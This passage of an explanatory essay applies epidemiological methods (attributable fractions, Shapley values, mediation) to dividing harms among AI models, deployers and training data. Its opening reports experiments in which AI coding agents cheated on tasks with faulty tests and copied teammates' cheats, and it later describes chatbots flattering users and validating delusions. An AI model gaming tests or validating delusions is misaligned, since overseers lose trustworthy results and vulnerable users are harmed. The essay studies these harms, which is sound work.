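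Anything that made cheating common in one network therefore made its agents more likely both to have a cheating neighbour and to cheat. In some networks, honest agents posted warnings, which reduced cheating and so left fewer agents with a cheating neighbour. Cheating also depended on the programming problem. On one of the two problems, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, and most of them would have had no cheating neighbour. Pooling all these networks would tend to exaggerate a neighbour's influence.

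Experiments that assign the exposure provide a check. When Vaid showed agents a teammate's cheat without any label, 54 of 84 cheated. In a separate experiment, where agents saw no teammate's work and were not told which work the system accepted, 4 of 68 cheated. Both experiments used the same model as the networks. The relative risk is about 11, half the network figure, but the attributable fraction is still 91 per cent.

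Vaid also used assignment to separate the effect of the system's approval of a cheat from the effect of the cheat itself. When Vaid left the code unchanged but added a note that an audit had reversed the approval, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The approval therefore accounts for 29 per cent of the copying. These figures apply to programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they do not measure how often agents in real organisations come across a cheat.

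### One model in several hospitals

Where nobody can run an experiment, researchers can compare places that use the same model under different conditions. The longest record of such comparisons is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, the American company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 on this measure in outside tests of the original model.

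Because the software was the same everywhere, differences between the hospitals must explain most of that range, though the hospitals may not have chosen those differences. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A difference between sites reflects both how each hospital uses a model and who its patients are.

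*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing two versions of the model on the same patients, across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Performance ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for its replacement. The newer version did better at every site, and differences between patients cannot explain the improvement.

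The improvement can't be attributed to Epic's new design alone, because each health system had also adjusted the new version using records of its own past patients. The new version sent alerts to staff, while the old one ran silently. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the new version look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues consider a large distortion unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

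Their data also contain a deployment problem that the accuracy scores leave out. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can provide one. The study therefore excluded between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital could use a model with a high accuracy score and still get no useful warning for nearly a third of its sepsis patients.

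### Before and after a change

A model update can serve as a natural experiment on the model if the deployer changes nothing else. A policy change can do the same for deployment if the model stays fixed. HMRC made such a policy change when it dropped the payroll check after its pilot, although the scheme grew at the same time.

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a change with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Suppose one benefits office drops its human check and its wrongly stopped payments rise from 3 to 12 per 1,000 claims. At a similar office that keeps its check, they rise from 3 to 5 over the same months, perhaps because new claim forms confused people. Subtracting the second rise (2) from the first (9) gives an effect of 7 per 1,000. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both offices would have followed the same trend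 if neither had changed its policy.

One change reveals only two of the four risks. To find the others, researchers need sites that make several changes in different orders. For example, one office with a flawed model and no check might repair the model first, while a similar office adds the check first. Together, their rates of harm would give all four risks.

Chatbot companies rarely change one thing at a time. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links reviews of Character AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, to the version in use when each review appeared. A new version may combine a different model with new features and a new interface, so we cannot tell from a drop in ratings which of these changes users disliked. People who write reviews may also differ from users who don't.

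### Incident reports

Incident databases lack both a count of users and cases of harm that did not involve AI. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of psychological harm, all of which involve a chatbot because the collection includes only such cases. The share of harmed people who had the exposure, p in Miettinen's formula, is therefore 100 per cent by design, and the relative risk is unknown. Most of the reports involve ChatGPT, but this may only reflect its market share.

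A case-control study could supply the missing comparison. Researchers would compare people who had suffered the harm, whether or not they used a chatbot, with similar people who had not suffered it. Suppose 30 of 100 people treated for self-harm had used chatbots heavily, compared with 20 of 100 similar people. The odds of heavy use are 30/70 in the first group and 20/80 in the second, a ratio of about 1.7. For a rare harm, this ratio is close to the relative risk. If nothing else distinguished the groups, heavy use would account for 0.3 × 0.7/1.7, or about 12 per cent, of the self-harm.

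Reports are more useful for suggesting how a harm came about. Almost half of the 185 case records describe the chatbot validating the user's delusion. Researchers can test this specific behaviour, and developers can try to fix it before anyone knows how common the harm is.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Whether chatbot use leads some people to harm themselves is still disputed, and the evidence is of many kinds. Epidemiologists often assess such evidence using nine "viewpoints" that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, dose-response, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He meant them as aids to judgement, not a checklist. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) compared them with newer methods, including the component-cause model. They found that strength, temporality,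 plausibility and experiment were the most widely shared across these approaches. They reinterpreted consistency and specificity, warned against relying on dose-response, and saw little use for coherence and analogy.

We can't yet judge how strong the association is, because we don't have a relative risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a lack of systematic studies and finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

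Consistency between studies is also difficult to interpret. Shimonovich and colleagues point out that studies can agree because they share a bias, so they give more weight to unexplained disagreements. Evidence on the companion chatbot Replika is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,006 student users, 30 of whom volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations that found harmful behaviour, some of it related to substance use or self-harm. But users chose which excerpts to share, so the analysis cannot show how common such behaviour is. It also cannot show whether anyone harmed themselves afterwards.

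Both findings could be right. A chatbot may protect some people and endanger others. Monotonicity then fails, and the relative risk could be close to 1 even if the chatbot causes many harms.

Temporality, the requirement that a cause come before its effect, is hard to establish here because loneliness or suicidal thoughts may have led people to chatbots in the first place. The same problem weakens any dose-response pattern. The safety report cites studies that link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness, but lonely people may well talk to companions for longer.

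Bradford Hill's idea of specificity, that one exposure should lead to one disease, rarely holds. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest looking instead for an outcome that the exposure could not have caused. Researchers could compare the rate of self-harm among future heavy users, in the year before they first used a chatbot, with the rate among non-users over the same period. If future heavy users already had a higher rate, prior distress would explain at least part of any later difference.

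The evidence for a plausible mechanism is better. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a chatbot that favours agreement could make even a perfectly rational user confident of a false belief. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes experiments on simulated mental health conversations. Replacing a user's message with a calmer one changed the chatbot's next reply, which shows that the user influences the danger. Replacing one of the chatbot's messages with a safer one made its later replies safer for at least five turns. The first study modelled false beliefs rather than injuries, and neither study observed self-harm.

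Experiments with people have been too small to settle the matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. A trial this small and short would probably include too few cases of self-harm to detect even a large increase.

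Natural experiments are the remaining source of evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI released an extremely flattering update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and then withdrew it. In the 185 reports, harms began mostly between April and September 2025. This timing fits an effect of the update only loosely, because ChatGPT use was growing anyway and many of the harms would have begun after the update was withdrawn. The update could have caused those later harms only if they took months to develop. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August and later announced looser restrictions after a period of caution about mental health.

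On this evidence, chatbots may well contribute to some cases of self-harm, but nobody can estimate what share. Lawsuits over particular deaths raise a separate question because each concerns a single person. Dividing responsibility between the model and its deployment is even harder. In the same month as the flattering update, which changed the model, OpenAI added a product feature that let ChatGPT carry memory from one conversation to the next. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these two changes using reports that record only when a harm began.

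## Dividing the harm when causes interact

Suppose an agency has solved these problems of evidence and knows all four risks in the benefits example: 1 wrongly stopped payment per 1,000 claims with neither flaw, 3 with only the model flaw, 2 with only the deployment flaw and 10 with both. Among 1,000 claims exposed to both flaws, ten claimants lose payments they were entitled to, and we want to know how much of that harm is due to the model and how much to the missing human check.

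The attributable fractions are 80 per cent for the model flaw and 70 per cent for the deployment flaw. These add up to 150 per cent, although repairing both flaws would prevent only 9 of the 10 losses.

The excess arises because claimants whose losses needed both flaws count towards both fractions. The same happens with real diseases. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, add up the published fractions of oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to five risk factors, including smoking and alcohol, and get 115.8 per cent.

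The sum can also be too small. Suppose either flaw alone led to 10 wrongly stopped payments, and both together also led to 10. Repairing only one flaw would prevent none of them, so each fraction would be zero, and the developer and the deployer could both truthfully say that their own flaw made no difference. Yet repairing both flaws would prevent 9 of the 10.

The fractions add up properly when the effects of the flaws are additive. If the risk with both flaws were 4 per 1,000 (1 from ordinary mistakes, 2 from the model and 1 from the missing check), the fractions would be 50 per cent for the model and 25 per cent for the missing check, leaving 25 per cent for ordinary mistakes.

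A wrong total can also come from using the wrong formula. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, give an example with two exposures that never occur in the same person. One affects 20 per cent of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30 per cent and triples it. They attribute 16.7 per cent of cases to the first and 37.5 per cent to the second, a total of 54.2 per cent, although the two exposures together cause only about 44 per cent. The total is too high because they use Levin's formula even though many people without one exposure have the other. Miettinen's formula gives 11.1 and 33.3 per cent, which add up to the right total.

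### Repairing one flaw at a time

One way to avoid double counting is to imagine repairing the flaws one at a time and credit each repair only with the additional losses it prevents. The resulting shares are called sequential attributable fractions.

| Order of repair | Model flaw | Deployment flaw | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 80% (from 10 losses to 2) | 10% (from 2 to 1) | 10% |
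| Deployment first | 20% (from 3 to 1) | 70% (from 10 to 3) | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Together, the two flaws account for 90 per cent in either order. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) shows that the total never depends on the order, however many factors there are, because it compares the actual world with one in which none of the factors exist. How that total is divided does depend heavily on the order, because the flaw repaired first gets credit for every loss that needed both.

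If there is no reason to prefer one order, we can average each flaw's share across the orders. The average share is 50 per cent for the model and 40 per cent for deployment. The remaining 10 per cent is the one loss that would have happened anyway. Game theorists call the average share the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in the early 1950s for dividing what a group of players achieves together.

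Epidemiologists use average attributable fractions to divide cases of a disease among its causes. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, applied the method to chronic cough among 4,270 people in a Norwegian county. Smoking, exposure to gas or dust at work, and living in a town or the countryside together accounted for 60.2 per cent of cases. The average shares were 35.0 per cent for smoking, 12.5 per cent for work exposure and 12.7 per cent for residence. The estimates were quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for smoking of 25.3 to 44.6 per cent.

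Three factors can be removed in 6 orders and ten factors in more than 3.6 million, but a computer can average a random sample of about 1,000 orders with little error. For AI harms, finding the risks is likely to be harder than averaging, because each added factor doubles the number of combinations whose risk must be known.

The 2016 paper also suggests giving more weight to the more plausible orders. Suppose the agency could restore human checks next week but would need a year to get a new model. If we gave three quarters of the weight to repairing deployment first, the model's share would fall to 35 per cent and deployment's would rise to 55. This weighting makes sense for planning repairs but is harder to justify when assigning responsibility for past losses, because how quickly someone can repair a flaw now does not change what the flaw did then.

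### Counting the claimants behind the shares

Responsibility concerns harm that has already happened to particular people, but average shares describe hypothetical repairs. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) start with the people harmed and arrive at the same shares in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*.

They classify each person by whether harm would occur in each of four situations: with neither factor, only the first, only the second, or both. This gives 16 possible patterns, of which six remain under monotonicity, the assumption that neither factor ever protects anyone. For the benefits agency, the types are as follows, where *x* is the unknown number of claimants whom either flaw alone would harm.

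| Type of claimant | Harmed when | Number per 1,000 claims | Responsibility (model, deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | Never | 990 | None, since no harm occurs |
| Doomed | Always | 1 | 0%, 0% |
| Model-only | The model flaw is present | 2 − *x* | 100%, 0% |
| Deployment-only | The deployment flaw is present | 1 − *x* | 0%, 100% |
| Parallel | Either flaw is present | *x* | 50%, 50% |
| Synergistic | Both flaws are present | 6 + *x* | 50%, 50% |

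The number of claimants of each type follows from the four risks. One claimant is harmed with neither flaw, so one is doomed. The model flaw alone harms 3, who are the doomed claimant, the parallel type and the model-only type, so there are 2 − *x* of the model-only type. The deployment flaw alone harms 2, and subtracting the doomed and parallel claimants leaves 1 − *x* of the deployment-only type. Both flaws together harm 10, and subtracting all the other types leaves 6 + *x* who needed both.

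No type can have a negative number of members, so *x* lies between 0 and 1. Between 6 and 7 of the 10 losses therefore needed both flaws. The four risks cannot narrow this range, and even perfect data on them would not show which of the ten claimants belong to which type.

The final column of the table contains the equal-split rule. A flaw takes full responsibility for a loss if it alone made the difference, and two flaws take half each if both played a part. The model's total is then

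(2 − *x*) + *x*/2 + (6 + *x*)/2 = 5,

and deployment's total is

(1 − *x*) + *x*/2 + (6 + *x*)/2 = 4.

The unknown *x* cancels out, so the model is responsible for 5 of the 10 losses, deployment for 4 and the background for 1.

The same steps work for any four risks. Write R₀ for the risk with neither flaw, R(M) for the model flaw only, R(D) for the deployment flaw only and R(B) for both. The shares are

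model: [R(B) + R(M) − R(D) − R₀] / 2R(B),

deployment: [R(B) + R(D) − R(M) − R₀] / 2R(B),

background: R₀ / R(B).

The two orders of repair explain why the model's share is its Shapley value. Repairing the model first prevents R(B) − R(D), and repairing it second prevents R(M) − R₀. Dividing the average of these by R(B) gives the formula above.

The two methods also agree for each type of claimant. If a loss needed both flaws, whichever repair comes first prevents it. If either flaw alone could cause it, only the second repair prevents it. Each repair comes first in one order and second in the other, so in both cases each gets half the credit.

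This agreement between equal splitting and the average share can fail with three factors. Suppose an inflated score leads to a loss whenever the official's review is useless. Either lack of time or lack of access to the claimant's file would make the review useless, and officials at this agency lack both. The average share is two thirds for the score and one sixth for each failing in the review. An equal split would give each of the three factors a third.

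The formula for two factors assumes monotonicity, no confounding (claims with and without each flaw would otherwise face the same risks), and that neither factor causes the other. The last assumption may be false for training data and a model. Evidence could count against any of these assumptions, but no study of claimants could show the equal-split rule to be wrong, because it is a choice about how to treat shared cases.

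### Smoking, asbestos and other rules

Luo and colleagues apply their formula to a Norwegian study from 1986. Lung cancer risk was 0.12 per cent among people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95 per cent with smoking only, 0.67 per cent with asbestos only and 4.51 per cent with both. For a worker with lung cancer who had both exposures, the shares are

smoking: (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / 9.02 = 51.77%,

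asbestos: (4.51 + 0.67 − 0.95 − 0.12) / 9.02 = 45.57%,

background: 0.12 / 4.51 = 2.66%.

The ordinary attributable fractions are about 85 per cent for smoking and 79 per cent for asbestos. The average shares are nearly equal because between 67 and 79 per cent of these cancers would not have occurred without both exposures, and the rule splits those cases equally between the two. The small difference between the shares comes entirely from the risks of each exposure alone.

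Luo and colleagues also try other rules. Their "balanced" rule assigns more responsibility to a person's existing vulnerability, with 32.55 per cent going to smoking, 30.07 to asbestos and 37.38 to the background. A workplace-oriented rule, for cases where an employer's negligence seems worse than smoking, assigns asbestos between 56.19 and 57.41 per cent. This is a range because the unknown number of parallel cases no longer cancels out. A smoking-oriented rule assigns smoking between 61.15 and 62.37 per cent.

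We can apply such rules to the benefits agency by replacing smoking with the model and asbestos with deployment. The table also includes a rule that assigns every shared loss to whoever acted last. Luo and colleagues describe a similar custom in online marketing, where advertisers credit a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked.

| Rule | Model flaw | Deployment flaw | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
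| Equal split | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Balanced | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Workplace-oriented | 39–40% | 51–52% | 9% |
| Last actor takes shared losses | 10–20% | 70–80% | 10% |

The four risks are the same in every row. Two of the rules give the model the larger share and the other two give it to deployment, so the evidence does not establish that the model was the more important cause.

Sometimes the ranking does not depend on the rule. In a hypothetical version of the cancer data, Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone from 0.67 to 4.00 per cent. Asbestos then has the largest share under all four rules they test, including the one designed to count against smoking. Trying several defensible rules is therefore a useful check on any claim about who contributed most.

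Another option is to report the interaction as a separate category, as Lee and Wu do, instead of splitting the shared losses. They assume that no two sufficient causes are completed at the same moment, which here would make *x* zero. Under that assumption, 20 per cent of the losses are due to the model alone, 10 per cent to deployment alone, 60 per cent to the two together and 10 per cent to the background.

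These categories add up to 100 per cent and still show how much harm a repair would prevent. Repairing the model would prevent 80 per cent, which is the model's 20 per cent plus the shared 60. Lee and Wu divide oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan in the same way, attributing 18.5 per cent to chewing betel quid alone, 19.7 per cent to smoking alone and 27.1 per cent to the combination. Ending betel chewing would therefore prevent 45.6 per cent of the deaths. This breakdown is more informative than an average share for anyone choosing a repair, but it does not help someone who has to divide the shared part between two parties.

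### Must the causes add up to 100 per cent?

Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, objects to forcing causes to sum to 100 per cent. One of her main examples is a 1981 table by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, which lists the proportions of American cancer deaths due to different factors. Their best estimates were 35 per cent for diet, 30 for tobacco, a tentative 10 for infection and smaller figures for eight other factors. The estimates totalled about 97 per cent.

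Doll and Peto knew that causes of cancer interact, and warned in their article against "a neat balance sheet adding up to 100%". But they chose to ignore the problem in the rest of the article, and many readers took the table as a division of all cancer deaths. When Peto published almost the same estimates in 1985, he added a total of "200 or more". He explained in a note that one cancer may have several causes and that the listed figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

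Removing either the mutation or the diet would prevent every case of phenylketonuria, so the shares attributed to the two causes can correctly total 200 per cent. Krieger cites a 1968 analysis that described the disease as 100 per cent genetic and 100 per cent environmental. She also repeats a comparison by the primatologist Hans Kummer, who thought it useless to ask whether the drumming we hear comes from the drummer or the drum.

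Krieger describes the related mistake of treating the share of *variation* that a factor explains as its share of causation. In 2015, Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found that cancer was more common in tissues whose stem cells divide more often. The number of divisions explained about 65 per cent of the differences between tissues, and they concluded that only a third of those differences was due to environment or inheritance. Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin replied with a thought experiment. If someone exposed the whole population to a substance that doubled every type of cancer, it would cause half of all cases, but the number of divisions would still explain about 65 per cent of the differences between tissues. Likewise, if differences between models explained 65 per cent of the variation in error rates between agencies, this would not show that models caused 65 per cent of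 the errors.

Krieger is right that there is no natural way to divide a harm among interacting causes, but she overstates her case when she claims that the fractions for different causes must always add up to more than 100 per cent. The total need not exceed 100 per cent if the causes act in separate cases, and it can be well below 100 per cent if either cause alone would have been enough.

Average shares divide the number of harms among causes by a stated rule, and are not meant to be natural shares. Erren and Morfeld recommend them for dividing harm among interacting causes, a problem they call "shared responsibilities". For a case of phenylketonuria, the rule assigns half to the mutation and half to the diet. The only biological fact we can infer from this split is that both were necessary.

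Supporters of average shares also point to a mathematical result: the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies certain conditions. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total effect of all the factors.
- **Missingness:** a factor that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing.
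- **Symmetry:** factors that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
- **Linearity:** if we add two sets of harms together, each factor's shares add too.

The result shows only that anyone who accepts all four conditions has to use the average. It does not refute Krieger, because she rejects efficiency, the condition that the shares add up. Symmetry is also open to dispute. It rules out giving a larger share to the more negligent of two parties whose flaws had identical effects, so anyone who wants the shares to reflect blame will reject it.

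Average shares are also a poor guide to prevention. The model's average share is 50 per cent, but repairing it prevents 80 per cent of the losses if it is repaired first and 20 per cent if it is repaired second. Like Levine, Krieger prefers to estimate what particular changes would achieve. She cites a study which found that a minimum wage of $15 an hour in New York City could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths, mostly in poorer communities. That estimate did not require dividing the deaths among low pay, poor housing and bad diets, and an agency choosing what to repair does not need to divide its losses among causes either. It needs a division only if several parties have to share something fixed, such as the cost of compensating the ten claimants.

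### Who is on the list?

Suppose a harm required a flaw in the developer's model, a careless choice by the deployer and weak oversight by an institution. Removing any one of them would have prevented the harm, so each gets a third of the responsibility.

Now suppose an investigator separates the developer's fault into two, one in its training data and one in how it built the model, and the harm needed both. There are now four necessary factors with a quarter each. The developer's total rises from a third to a half, and the deployer's and the institution's shares each fall from a third to a quarter, although the events are the same.

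Combining factors, by contrast, reduces their total share. If one company was both developer and deployer, it would have two thirds of the responsibility if its roles were counted separately, but half if it were counted as a single party alongside the institution. Leaving a factor out shifts its share to the others, so if the investigator never considers the institution's oversight, the developer and the deployer get half each.

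Splitting a party's conduct into more factors can lower its share as well as raise it. In the example of the useless review, the agency had given its officials neither enough time nor access to the files. Counted separately, these failings have one sixth each, or a third in total. Counted as one failing, they have half. The share falls because either failing alone would have made the review useless, so each matters less when the other is present. An agency with two such failings can therefore receive a smaller share if the investigator lists them separately.

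One solution is to divide the harm among organisations first and then divide each organisation's share among its own faults. In the first example, the developer's share would stay at a third however many faults the investigator found, and the data and the model would each get a sixth. But the shares would still depend on how organisations are counted, since a ministry, a regulator and a legislature could count as one institution or as three. Whoever does the calculation should fix the list of organisations before seeing the results, and show how other reasonable lists would change them.

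### What each party could have done

Shares also depend on what would have happened if each party had acted properly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. The chance of failing to stop after braking is 20 per cent for the first car and 60 per cent for the second.

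Neither car brakes. If only the second had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.6. If only the first had braked, it would have been 0.2, and if both had, it would have been 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. The first car's share is the average of what its braking would have prevented in the two orders:

½(1 − 0.2) + ½(0.6 − 0.12) = 0.64.

The second car's share is ½(1 − 0.6) + ½(0.2 − 0.12) = 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 was unavoidable. Both cars did the same thing, but the first has a much larger share because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib do not present these figures as a measure of moral responsibility.

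This feature can reward incompetence, though it seems reasonable to expect more of whoever could have done more. Suppose the benefits agency's officials were so badly trained that, when checking inflated scores, they would still wrongly stop 8 payments per 1,000 instead of 3. The agency skips the check, and 10 claimants lose their payments, as before. Deployment's share is now (10 + 2 − 8 − 1)/20 = 15 per cent, down from 40, while the model's rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

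The agency has reduced its share by having worse officials. We can avoid this by comparing its conduct with a *competent* check, which brings its share back to 40 per cent. That comparison is no longer purely causal, because it includes a judgement about what the agency owed its claimants.

### When AI protects some people

Monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail. Even well-known risk factors can protect some people. Lee and Wu give the example of light drinking, which may reduce the risk of heart disease. Stopping payments without a human check could also protect some claimants, because it prevents officials from making mistakes.

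Suppose that when officials check inflated scores, all 3 claimants per 1,000 who lose their payments lose them because of the officials' own errors, so they would have kept them without a check. These 3 are therefore not among the 10 who lose their payments when both flaws are present, nor is the one claimant who would lose them with neither flaw. Suppose also that the 2 claimants harmed by the deployment flaw alone are among the 10.

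For those 2, only the missing check matters, so deployment bears full responsibility. The other 8 needed both flaws, so the model and deployment are each responsible for 4. Under the equal-split rule, deployment's true share is now 60 per cent and the model's is 40, with nothing left for the background. The four risks are still 1, 3, 2 and 10, so the formula would still assign 50 per cent to the model, 40 to deployment and 10 to the background. It would wrongly rank the model above deployment, and nobody could detect the error from those risks alone.

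Luo and colleagues regard monotonicity as empirically supported in the cancer data because the risk rises with each added exposure. The risks in this example rise in the same way, as we would expect if no factor ever protected anyone. But a rising risk shows only that a factor harms more people than it protects. To make monotonicity believable, the agency would need evidence about how its errors arise, for instance from officials reviewing the same claims with and without the scores.

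A factor's average share can be negative if it protects more people than it harms. Suppose there are 6 losses per 1,000 claims with neither an AI model nor a particular deployment shortcut, 2 with the model alone, 8 with the shortcut alone and 10 with both. The formula gives the model a share of (10 + 2 − 8 − 6)/20, or minus 10 per cent. This is a net effect: averaged over the two orders of introducing the factors, the model prevents slightly more losses than it causes. It cannot be the model's share of responsibility for the 10 losses that occurred. The shortcut alone harms only 8 claimants, so at least 2 of those 10 would have kept their payments without the model.

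## Separating training data from the model

The formula for average shares assumes that neither factor causes the other. This assumption fails for training data and a model, because flawed records do most of their harm by producing a flawed model. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 10 payments per 1,000 claims with a flawed model and 1 with a sound model, whether or not the training records were flawed. The formula would give the data a share of (10 + 1 − 10 − 1)/20, which is zero. But if flawed records made the model flawed, clean records would have prevented 9 of the 10 wrongly stopped payments.

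### Total, direct and mediated effects

The total effect of the data is how much the harm would have changed if the records had been sound and everything that depends on them had changed accordingly. The mediated, or indirect, effect is the part that passes through the model. The direct effect is the part that reaches claimants in some other way.

Suppose an agency's old fraud records are flawed because investigators looked harder at one group. A model trained on them inflates the fraud scores of 50 per cent of that group's claims. With sound records, other faults in the model would still inflate the scores of 10 per cent. The agency wrongly stops 10 payments per 1,000 claims with inflated scores and 2 per 1,000 other claims. Officials also see the old investigations in claimants' files and become suspicious, which adds 2 wrongly stopped payments per 1,000 claims, whatever the score.

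With flawed records, the group loses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 8 payments per 1,000 claims. With sound records, it would lose 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The total effect of the data is therefore 5.2 lost payments per 1,000 claims, 2 directly and 3.2 through the model.

The attributable fraction for the data is 5.2/8, or 65 per cent. If the agency instead prevented every inflated score and left the records in the files, the losses would fall to 4, so the fraction for inflated scores is 50 per cent. The two fractions add up to 115 per cent, but removing both causes would leave 2 losses, a reduction of only 75 per cent. The extra 40 percentage points are the mediated effect, which both fractions include.

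Mason and Tu's *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008) proposes a way to count harm only once when one cause acts through another. Their main example is smoking in pregnancy, which can lead to low birth weight, which raises the risk of mild intellectual disability. They argue that the harm smoking does by lowering birth weight should be attributed to smoking. Their method therefore assigns the earlier factor its total effect, and the later factor only the effect it would have had without the earlier one.

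At the agency, the data's share is 65 per cent. Flawed records make inflated scores five times as common, so the next step is to cut the rate of inflated scores from 50 to 10 per cent while keeping the risks for each kind of claim unchanged. The remaining inflated scores cause 0.8 losses per 1,000 claims, which is 10 per cent of the original 8. The two shares now add up to the correct 75 per cent. When the factors interact, the shares do not add up to the joint effect, and Mason and Tu report the difference separately. In one of their hypothetical data sets, the shares are 14.3 per cent for the earlier factor, 29.1 per cent for the later one and 6.6 per cent for the interaction.

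They prefer this to averaging over all orders of removal, which requires assuming that a later cause stays as common as before when an earlier one is removed. In a chain, removing the earlier cause makes the later one rarer.

Their method has a serious drawback for dividing responsibility, because it favours whichever cause comes first on the list. If we listed the investigators' habits ahead of the data, and those habits fully explained the flawed records, the method would attribute the whole 65 per cent to the habits and none to the data. Mason and Tu also warn that their method does not prove causation and that its results depend on the assumed order.

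Evidence for each link in a causal chain does not establish a total effect either. In another of their invented data sets, high altitude lowers birth weight and lighter babies die more often, but altitude has no effect on deaths because the safest weight is also lower there. Similarly, if new training records raised every fraud score by ten points and the agency raised its threshold by the same amount, it would stop the same payments as before.

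### Two remedies for one fault

In a second invented example, we can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing two decisions that people can make separately: whether to clean the training data, and whether to correct the model's scores after training. A developer can correct the scores whichever records the model learned from, so neither decision has to cause the other.

| Remedy | Payments wrongly stopped per 1,000 claims |
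|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Clean data only | 4 |
| Correction after training only | 3 |
| Both | 2 |

Clean data would prevent 6 of the 10 losses and correcting the scores would prevent 7, but both together would prevent only 8. Either remedy alone would therefore have prevented at least 5 of the losses (6 + 7 − 8 = 5). Each of those losses required both flawed records and a failure to correct the scores, so neither the supplier of the records nor the developer can deny causing them by pointing to the other's part in them.

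The average share is 35 per cent for the data and 45 per cent for the missing correction, and the remaining 20 per cent is background. But once the developer has corrected the scores, cleaning the data prevents only 1 more loss.

The second remedy is still useful because the first may fail. If the correction had a one in five chance of doing nothing, the expected number of losses would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 with flawed data and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 with clean data. Cleaning the data would then prevent an expected 2 losses instead of 1.

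### Measuring what the data did

Both examples take as given what would happen with clean data. A real developer has to find out how its model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data.

The most direct method is to retrain the model without the suspect records. This takes a lot of computation because every question needs another training run. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the records, so a single comparison may show a difference that removing the records did not cause. If two batches of records produce the same bias, removing only one changes little. Shapley values account for this overlap, but calculating them takes even more computation.

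Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its average error is as low as possible. We can picture this as finding the bottom of a valley. Each record pulls the model in some direction, and removing the record lets the bottom shift slightly. For a model trained on *n* records, the estimated change in some behaviour is

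g × H⁻¹ × r / n,

where r is the record's pull, H describes how steeply the valley curves, and g is how sensitive the behaviour is to each parameter. A steep valley means that the same pull moves the model less.

The picture assumes that the training loss has only one minimum and that training reached it. Neither is usually true for a large neural network. Zhang, Du and colleagues add in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2026) that most such methods describe the average model a data set would produce, while an investigator wants to know about the particular model that did the harm.

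Their own method attributes a model's behaviour to stages of its development. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large, varied body of text, then fine-tune it on narrower tasks. The effect of a stage is the difference between how the finished model performs and how it would have performed without that stage's updates. To estimate it, a developer records every update during training. The method then calculates how each update's effect would have grown or faded through the later updates, and adds up the effects for the stage. The developer can reuse these calculations for any later question about the model.

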